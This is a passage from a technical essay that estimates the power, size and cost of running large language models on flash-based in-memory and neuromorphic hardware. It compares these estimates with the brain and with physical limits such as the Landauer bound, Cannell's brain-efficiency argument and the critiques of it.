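- **Fewer bits per weight.** The flash chip's figures already assume weights of 3 to 4 bits. Earlier, 4-bit weights and a mixture of experts that uses a twentieth of its weights promised a 40-fold saving on a busy machine. Only the 20-fold part carries over to flash.
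- **Batching.** Sharing each fetched weight among 100 users cuts the six-card machine's power to 78 W per user, at 27 tokens a second. The flash machine has no fetches to share. With 100 users it would need about 72 W for each, at 40 tokens a second, so most of its advantage disappears.
- **Speculative decoding.** Checking several guessed tokens at once also saves fetches, but it adds arithmetic. If the model has to process six positions to gain four tokens, the flash arrays do one and a half times as much work per token.

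Some savings depend on the type of chip. Many of the numbers that pass between a model's layers are close to zero. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to set these numbers to exactly zero, using a cut-off learned separately for each table of weights. A zero input adds nothing to the result, so a suitable chip can skip all the weights that input would have multiplied.

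In a model with 370 million weights, this removed 76% of the MACs and lowered the average test score from 41.9% to 39.7%. A milder version removed 64% and scored 41.2%. A graphics processor gains little because it works on regular blocks of numbers and can't easily skip scattered zeros. A crossbar saves the current through the unused rows but still has to convert the total from every column, so it would get only part of the benefit.

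### A current model in flash

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an existing model that stores 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. With the combination, it would draw 35 W and take up about 1 litre in the middle case, or about 4 W and less than 0.2 litres in the optimistic case. These estimates leave out the cache. The arithmetic would take less than 3 W even in the middle case, where nearly all the rest is leakage.

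The model may not work well at the flash chip's accuracy. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* proposes keeping the most sensitive experts digital, which would take more power. Fetching a tenth of the weights used for each token from DRAM, at 8 bits each, would take 11 W. That would be tolerable in the middle case but would roughly quadruple the power in the optimistic one.

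Designs for complete machines also tend to mix types of memory. *ThAME* (Dhingra, Pal and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining non-volatile memory with DRAM for mixture-of-experts models, and reports up to 9.8 times the energy efficiency of competing designs. *NVLLM* (2026) proposes moving a model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights, into flash. It attributes 56 to 69% of the power of conventional designs for small devices to holding the weights in DRAM. Eliminating that share would cut total power only 2.3- to 3.2-fold, much less than the gain for the arithmetic alone.

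### Neuromorphic computers

Designers of neuromorphic computers aim for the brain's efficiency by copying more of how it works. The computers have many small cores, each with its own memory, and a core does little until another sends it a message. In the most brain-like programs, these messages are spikes.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 370 million weights on 24 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips. Each weight was −1, 0 or 1, and a working memory of fixed size replaced the usual cache, which grows with the text. The system generated 41.5 tokens a second, and each token took 0.405 J however long the text was.

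That is about 17 W, close to a brain's power, but the model has only 1/2,700 as many weights as the trillion-weight one. The test also left out the model's first and last layers, and the last layer would need about seven more chips. At the same number of weights per chip, a trillion weights would need about 65,000 chips.

The experiment also shows that a complete machine can perform much worse than projected. Abreu and colleagues had estimated 0.059 J per token from measurements on one chip, but later measured seven times that on 24 chips. The estimate included the idle power of all 24 chips but not the communication between them. The full system drew four times the predicted power and ran at 58% of the predicted speed. Abreu and colleagues expect further work to bring the energy per token down towards the original estimate.

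Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per token as small Transformers on NVIDIA's Jetson. One of those Transformers, Qwen2-500M, was much more capable, averaging 51.1% on six tests against 39.6% for the Loihi model. The reported advantage over an H100 is at least 14-fold, but the H100 was probably running poorly suited software. It took about 45 milliseconds per token, while a newer B300 running ordinary serving software took little more than one millisecond for models of this size.

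| Machine | Weights | Energy per token | Energy per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips, measured | 370 million | 0.405 J | 1,100 pJ |
| Loihi 2 with most inputs set to zero, projected | 370 million | 0.075 J | 200 pJ |
| B300 with one user, measured | 1.7 billion | 0.99 J | 580 pJ |
| Six-card machine with one user, estimated | 1 trillion | 150 J | 150 pJ |
| Flash machine, middle case | 1 trillion | 2.3 J | 2.3 pJ |

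The projected row is Richter and colleagues' estimate for their sparse model, which they haven't yet run on Loihi 2 chips. They assume that the chips draw the same power as before and that the time per token falls almost in proportion to the number of MACs.

SpiNNaker2 reaches 2.77 TOPS/W on 8-bit arithmetic when all the data fits in its own memory. Scholze and colleagues cite a small language model that used 0.065 J per inference on the chip and 1.19 J on an A100, an 18-fold saving, though SpiNNaker2 took eight times as long. They also measured single layers of larger networks whose data had to come from DRAM. Multiplying a table of weights by one list of inputs used 0.76 mJ on SpiNNaker2 and 2.65 mJ on the A100. Multiplying by many lists at once, as a busy data centre does, used 17 mJ on SpiNNaker2 and 4.2 mJ on the A100, so SpiNNaker2, like the in-memory chips, does best when it has one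 user.

The chip is much less efficient than a brain at processing spikes. It can handle 1.8 billion synaptic events a second. If it draws about 1.25 W at that rate, as it does when all its cores run ordinary code at the same speed, each event takes about 700 pJ, compared with roughly 0.2 pJ in the brain. Handling 10¹⁴ events a second would take 55,000 chips and about 69 kW. All 35,000 chips in the Dresden machine have about 700 GB of on-chip memory, less than the 1,000 GB needed for a trillion 8-bit weights.

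Dickman (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing*, describes a far more ambitious plan at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to design a machine with as many neurons as the human cortex in a two-square-metre box. The researchers calculate that it could run 250,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than a brain on 10 kW. Even at the lower speed, that would be equivalent to running one brain at normal speed on 0.04 W, about 1/500 of the power a real brain uses. Nothing measured on Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2 comes close to that efficiency. The largest neuromorphic machines so far have a little over 100 billion synaptic connections, about a thousandth as many as the brain.

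### Cost and manufacturing

Factories make chips on round wafers of silicon, usually 30 cm across. The flash machine's 0.2 m² would take about three wafers of logic, each bonded to a wafer of flash. Assuming each finished pair costs $10,000, the silicon would cost about $30,000. The hardwired-chip comparison implies a cost of $53,000 per H100 over three years, so six would cost about $320,000. A machine with 10¹⁴ weights would need about 280 wafer pairs, or $2.8 million.

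These calculations assume that nearly every unit works. For their prototype, Narayanan and colleagues bonded individual logic chips onto a flash wafer. Bonding whole wafers is a more mature process with good yields, but the chips on both wafers must be the same size and line up exactly. The flash wafer was also custom-made, so a manufacturer would need large orders to justify producing it. A million machines would need about 3 million wafer pairs, which would take a factory two and a half years to make at 100,000 pairs a month.

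Loading the model takes time too, because each unit has about 50 million analog cells that must be set one by one. *KVNAND* assumes a flash write takes 75 microseconds. At that speed, one pulse per cell would take about an hour, even with all 40,000 units working in parallel. If each cell needed ten pulses to reach the right level, loading would take about ten hours.

Software could be a larger obstacle. Ma and Patterson argue that computing inside memory chips is a poor fit for data centres, partly because programmers have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely exchange data. Each flash unit holds even less, about 13 MB. Ma and Patterson consider the approach more plausible for mobile devices, which run smaller models for one user.

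## How much further could power and size fall before physics stops them?

Physics would allow a machine that uses far less energy than the flash design. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ J, less than a hundred-millionth of what the flash chip uses for one multiply-accumulate (MAC). Conventional chips will reach engineering limits long before that minimum, probably once their arithmetic is a few hundred times more efficient.

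### The Landauer limit

A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, while an erased bit has only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states shrink, so the surroundings have to gain some, which they do by taking up heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat this can involve:

energy per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J.

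A practical switch needs more energy than the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion can flip a bit held in place by too little energy. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place. At the Landauer limit, that chance is one half, so the bit carries no information. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, limiting errors to one every two weeks requires an error rate of about 10⁻²⁵ per switch, so E has to be about 58 kT, or 84 times the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J per switch, drawn from several earlier analyses.

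The energy lost in erasing a bit also depends on speed. A circuit that erases a bit slowly and carefully can recover most of the energy that held it, and in principle loses only the Landauer minimum. Ordinary transistors discharge quickly and lose nearly all of that energy as heat. DaemonicSigil stresses this point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), arguing that reliability doesn't in itself raise the minimum. Cannell replies that every conventional computer does lose the energy used to hold the bit.

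The table compares the limit with figures from earlier sections and two new ones. The range for a logic gate comes from Ho and colleagues, and the figure for a spike comes from Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016).

| Event | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate in a modern chip | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One synaptic event in the brain, at 10¹⁴ a second | 2 × 10⁻¹³ J | 70 million |
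| One 8-bit MAC in a simulated digital circuit | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ J | 90 million |
| One MAC on the flash chip | 4.8 × 10⁻¹³ J | 170 million |
| Fetching one bit from an H200's memory | 7 × 10⁻¹² J | 2.4 billion |
| One spike | 10⁻¹⁰ J | 35 billion |

These multiples somewhat overstate the waste, because most of these events involve many bits. A spike, for instance, travels a long way and reaches about 1,000 synapses.

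### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limits

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If so, hardware could keep improving long after it matched the brain. But Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the practical limit for any conventional machine of its size.

His largest item is wiring. He models a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on reliably. At one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J) per tile, moving a bit takes about 10⁻¹⁹ J per nanometre, which is close to what real chips use. By his figures, the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring needs at least 1 W.

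The second item is arithmetic. He estimates that an 8-bit analog multiplication takes about 100,000 charge carriers. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, each multiplication uses 0.0016 pJ, a three-hundredth of what the flash chip uses for a MAC. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, he gets 0.1 to 1 W.

Together these come to between 1 and 2 W, and Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 W. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for its size. A smaller brain could use less energy because its wires would be shorter.

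Cannell finds more room to reduce size than power. If a tenth of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses each need 100,000 molecules of about a cubic nanometre, those molecules would fill only one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain's volume. He therefore thinks the brain's radius is 10 to 100 times larger than necessary, which means at least a thousandfold in volume. Axons, the fibres that carry spikes, may have less room to shrink, since Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* describes them as possibly already at or near their physical limit.

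He thinks heat is part of what stops the brain from shrinking. The brain's 10 W of heat leaves through about 0.01 m² of surface, or 1,000 W per square metre, similar to strong sunlight. A brain with a tenth of the radius would have a hundredth of the surface. If it still used 10 W and lost heat only by radiation, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin, or 900 °C.

### Do wires have to use that much energy?

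In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, and the wire model drew the most technical criticism. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

Byrnes explains the losses in real chips differently in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A wire has to charge up to the voltage that represents the bit, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage. On Ho and colleagues' figure for capacitance, one nanometre of wire at 0.7 volts takes

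2 × 10⁻¹⁹ farads × (0.7 volts)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁹ J

Cannell gets the same number from his tiles, but here it follows from a voltage that engineers chose. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips use that voltage for the wires too. Byrnes estimates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in the wire. Using that lower voltage would cut the energy by a factor of about 500,000.

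To get there, designers would need either a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch that works at around a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including microscopic mechanical relays and transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling. Some have worked in laboratories, but IBM seems to have abandoned one of the converter designs, and Byrnes isn't optimistic about any of the candidates.

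Another entrant calculated that 100 metres of coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ J) per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules at the lower end of Cannell's range.

Cannell replies that wires using less energy than his figure are larger or slower, so neither brains nor processors use them for short connections. That reasonably describes current engineering, and a coaxial cable wouldn't fit inside a chip. But it means his figure reflects a design trade-off rather than a physical limit. The 8 pJ per byte per centimetre used in earlier estimates describes today's wires well, but better switches could lower it.

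Without the wiring, Cannell's minimum falls to 0.1 to 1 W, which would put the brain 10 to 100 times above it. That remainder is also open to question, because a machine need not multiply with analog signals. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at 0.32 electronvolts, compared with thousands for the analog version. Cannell objects that this ignores how real multipliers work. Ho and colleagues' transistor counts suggest a figure between the two. An 8-bit multiplier would switch at least 120 transistors, which take about 120 electronvolts at one each. Allowing ten wire segments per transistor, as Cannell does, raises that to about 1,300, which is thousands of times DaemonicSigil's minimum but about an eighth of the analog figure.

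### Heat, spikes and wasted work

The argument about heat is weaker than the one about wires, because a liquid can carry heat from a small machine to a larger radiator elsewhere. Blood already carries heat away from the brain. According to Sandberg, 750 to 1,000 millilitres of blood flow through the brain each minute, which is enough to remove 20 W while warming by less than half a degree.

Active cooling lets processors give off far more heat than they could by radiation alone. An H100's main chip measures 814 mm², so if most of its 700 W is spent there, its surface gives off up to 860,000 W per square metre. To radiate that much heat, the chip would have to be at about 2,000 kelvin. A 20 W machine of 1.3 cubic centimetres, a thousandth of the brain's volume, would give off only about a thirtieth as much per square metre. Heat from the middle of the stack would still have to reach the surface,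 and the radiator would take up room elsewhere. Cannell acknowledges active cooling but points out that it forces processors into thin, flat layers, which limits how many connections they can have to memory.

One commenter on the prize announcement asked how a synapse could be near the limit when it releases some 10,000 molecules for each spike and then has to pump them back. The spike looks even further from the limit, since the 40 to 400 pJ quoted earlier is 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. Cannell replies that besides passing on a bit, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the weight for learning. This explains only part of the gap, because a spike's energy divided among 1,000 synapses is still 10⁷ to 10⁸ kT each, while Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication is about 4 × 10⁵ kT.

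Two scientists Carlsmith interviewed also doubted that the brain is close to the thermodynamic limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, considers this very unlikely and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects the energy for sending a bit along an axon to be very far above the minimum.

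Even if Cannell's figures are right and the brain performs each synaptic operation efficiently, it may perform many that the task doesn't need. Cannell believes the brain's "software" is efficient too, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

Gietelink Oldenziel announced the result in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), after more than 100 technical comments. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil (who co-wrote the study of chip limits with Ho) and a commenter called spxtr won $150 each. Cannell paid part of the prize money. The prizes rewarded new technical arguments, so they don't establish who was right, and Gietelink Oldenziel described himself as a layman. He had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but the debate left him much more sceptical. He called the tile model "likely invalid"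 but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

### How much better can conventional chips get?

Ho and colleagues estimate the limit for ordinary digital chips by adding the two main uses of energy:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

They give each quantity a range. For example, a 4-bit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors, and the voltage is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Drawing values at random from these ranges gives a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.0002 pJ each. They assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth as many per joule. This is still 207 times what an H100 achieves.

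The estimated 207-fold gain remaining over the H100 is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so it could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The gain also depends on numerical precision. The B200, rated at about 9 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, is some 500 times below the 4-bit limit. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, the 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

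Other estimates of the remaining improvement are lower. Cannell puts the processors of 2021 within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limit. He also cites an analysis by Cavin and colleagues, which implies that a processor could eventually have 100 times as many transistors in the same area but be only about three times as energy-efficient, so it would draw an unrealistic 10 kW at full speed.

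None of these gains would help the six-card machine much when it serves one user, because arithmetic takes only 1 J of the 150 J it uses per token. Ho and colleagues exclude analog and in-memory designs, so their limit doesn't apply to the flash machine. If the flash machine's arithmetic could reach Cannell's 0.0016 pJ, running a trillion-weight model at 40 tokens a second would take less than 0.1 W for arithmetic.

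Their leakage figures are more useful for that machine, because idle leakage was its most important hardware uncertainty. A low-leakage transistor of the type they describe leaks about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ W. If the machine's 0.2 m² of silicon held such transistors at the H100's transistor density, it would leak less than 3 W, compared with 18 W in the middle case. Nobody has shown leakage this low in a machine of that size, and SpiNNaker2's measured leakage is far higher.

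### Reversible and superconducting computers

A computer that never erases information avoids the Landauer limit. Most logic gates erase information. For example, an AND gate that outputs 0 leaves no record of which of three possible inputs it received. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so the machine can later run the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) explains that this saves energy only if the circuits also lose very little energy.

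A reversible machine has to store intermediate results that an ordinary chip would discard, which makes it larger, and it has to switch slowly to recover its energy. Small disturbances also build up and cause errors until the machine uses energy to correct them, whereas an ordinary chip removes them at every step. In 2023 Cannell described the field as little more than Frank, who works at Sandia National Laboratories, and some graduate students. None of the AI chips described above is reversible.

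Superconducting wires carry current without resistance, so they can move bits with very little energy loss. DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about 77 kelvin. Cannell considers them impractical for the foreseeable future.

Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature, but on Earth the energy used for refrigeration cancels the gain. At 77 kelvin, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit is about a quarter of that at 300 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 J of work to remove each joule of that heat, which brings the total back to the room-temperature limit. Superconductors can therefore help only by reducing losses that are far above the limit, and a brain-sized machine would have to fit the refrigerator inside it. Optical links also lose little energy over long distances,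 but light's wavelength makes them too bulky for most connections within a chip.

### How many operations does a task need?

Physics sets a minimum energy per operation, but nobody knows the fewest operations needed for a task such as proving a theorem. The table multiplies the low, middle and high estimates for the brain by three energies per operation: roughly the B200's 8-bit rating, roughly Ho and colleagues' limit for 8-bit arithmetic, and DaemonicSigil's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication. It covers only arithmetic.

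| Operations per second | Current chips (0.22 pJ) | Limit of conventional chips (0.001 pJ) | Thermodynamic minimum (5 × 10⁻⁸ pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 W | 0.01 W | 0.0000005 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 220 W | 1 W | 0.00005 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 22,000 W | 100 W | 0.005 W |

Uncertainty about the number of operations changes the answer 10,000-fold, much more than the gain left in conventional chips.

Sandberg argues that picking a number of operations first and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". He was objecting to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who argued in 2015 that a computer with the brain's abilities would need more than 10 terawatts, and that closing the gap with the brain would take about 120 years. At the average efficiency of computers then, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, far more than most estimates for the brain.

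His own comparisons illustrate the problem. On one model of neural activity, the brain loses about one bit of information per neuron per spike, or 10¹¹ bits a second. Erasing those takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W, which makes the brain's 20 W look almost 10¹¹ times too high. But if each synapse had to do the work of the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations, it would perform 1.2 million operations a second, and 20 W would pay for only about seven bit erasures per operation. The brain would then be close to the limit. (Sandberg's figure for the Landauer limit is too low, so these numbers use the correct one.)

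Sandberg concludes that the brain proves only that a system can be as efficient as the brain, and that other systems could do the same tasks with far more or far less energy. For instance, a person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a computer can do it in microseconds. At 20 W, the brain uses 72,000 J in that hour. A processor drawing 100 W would use 0.1 J even if it took a full millisecond.
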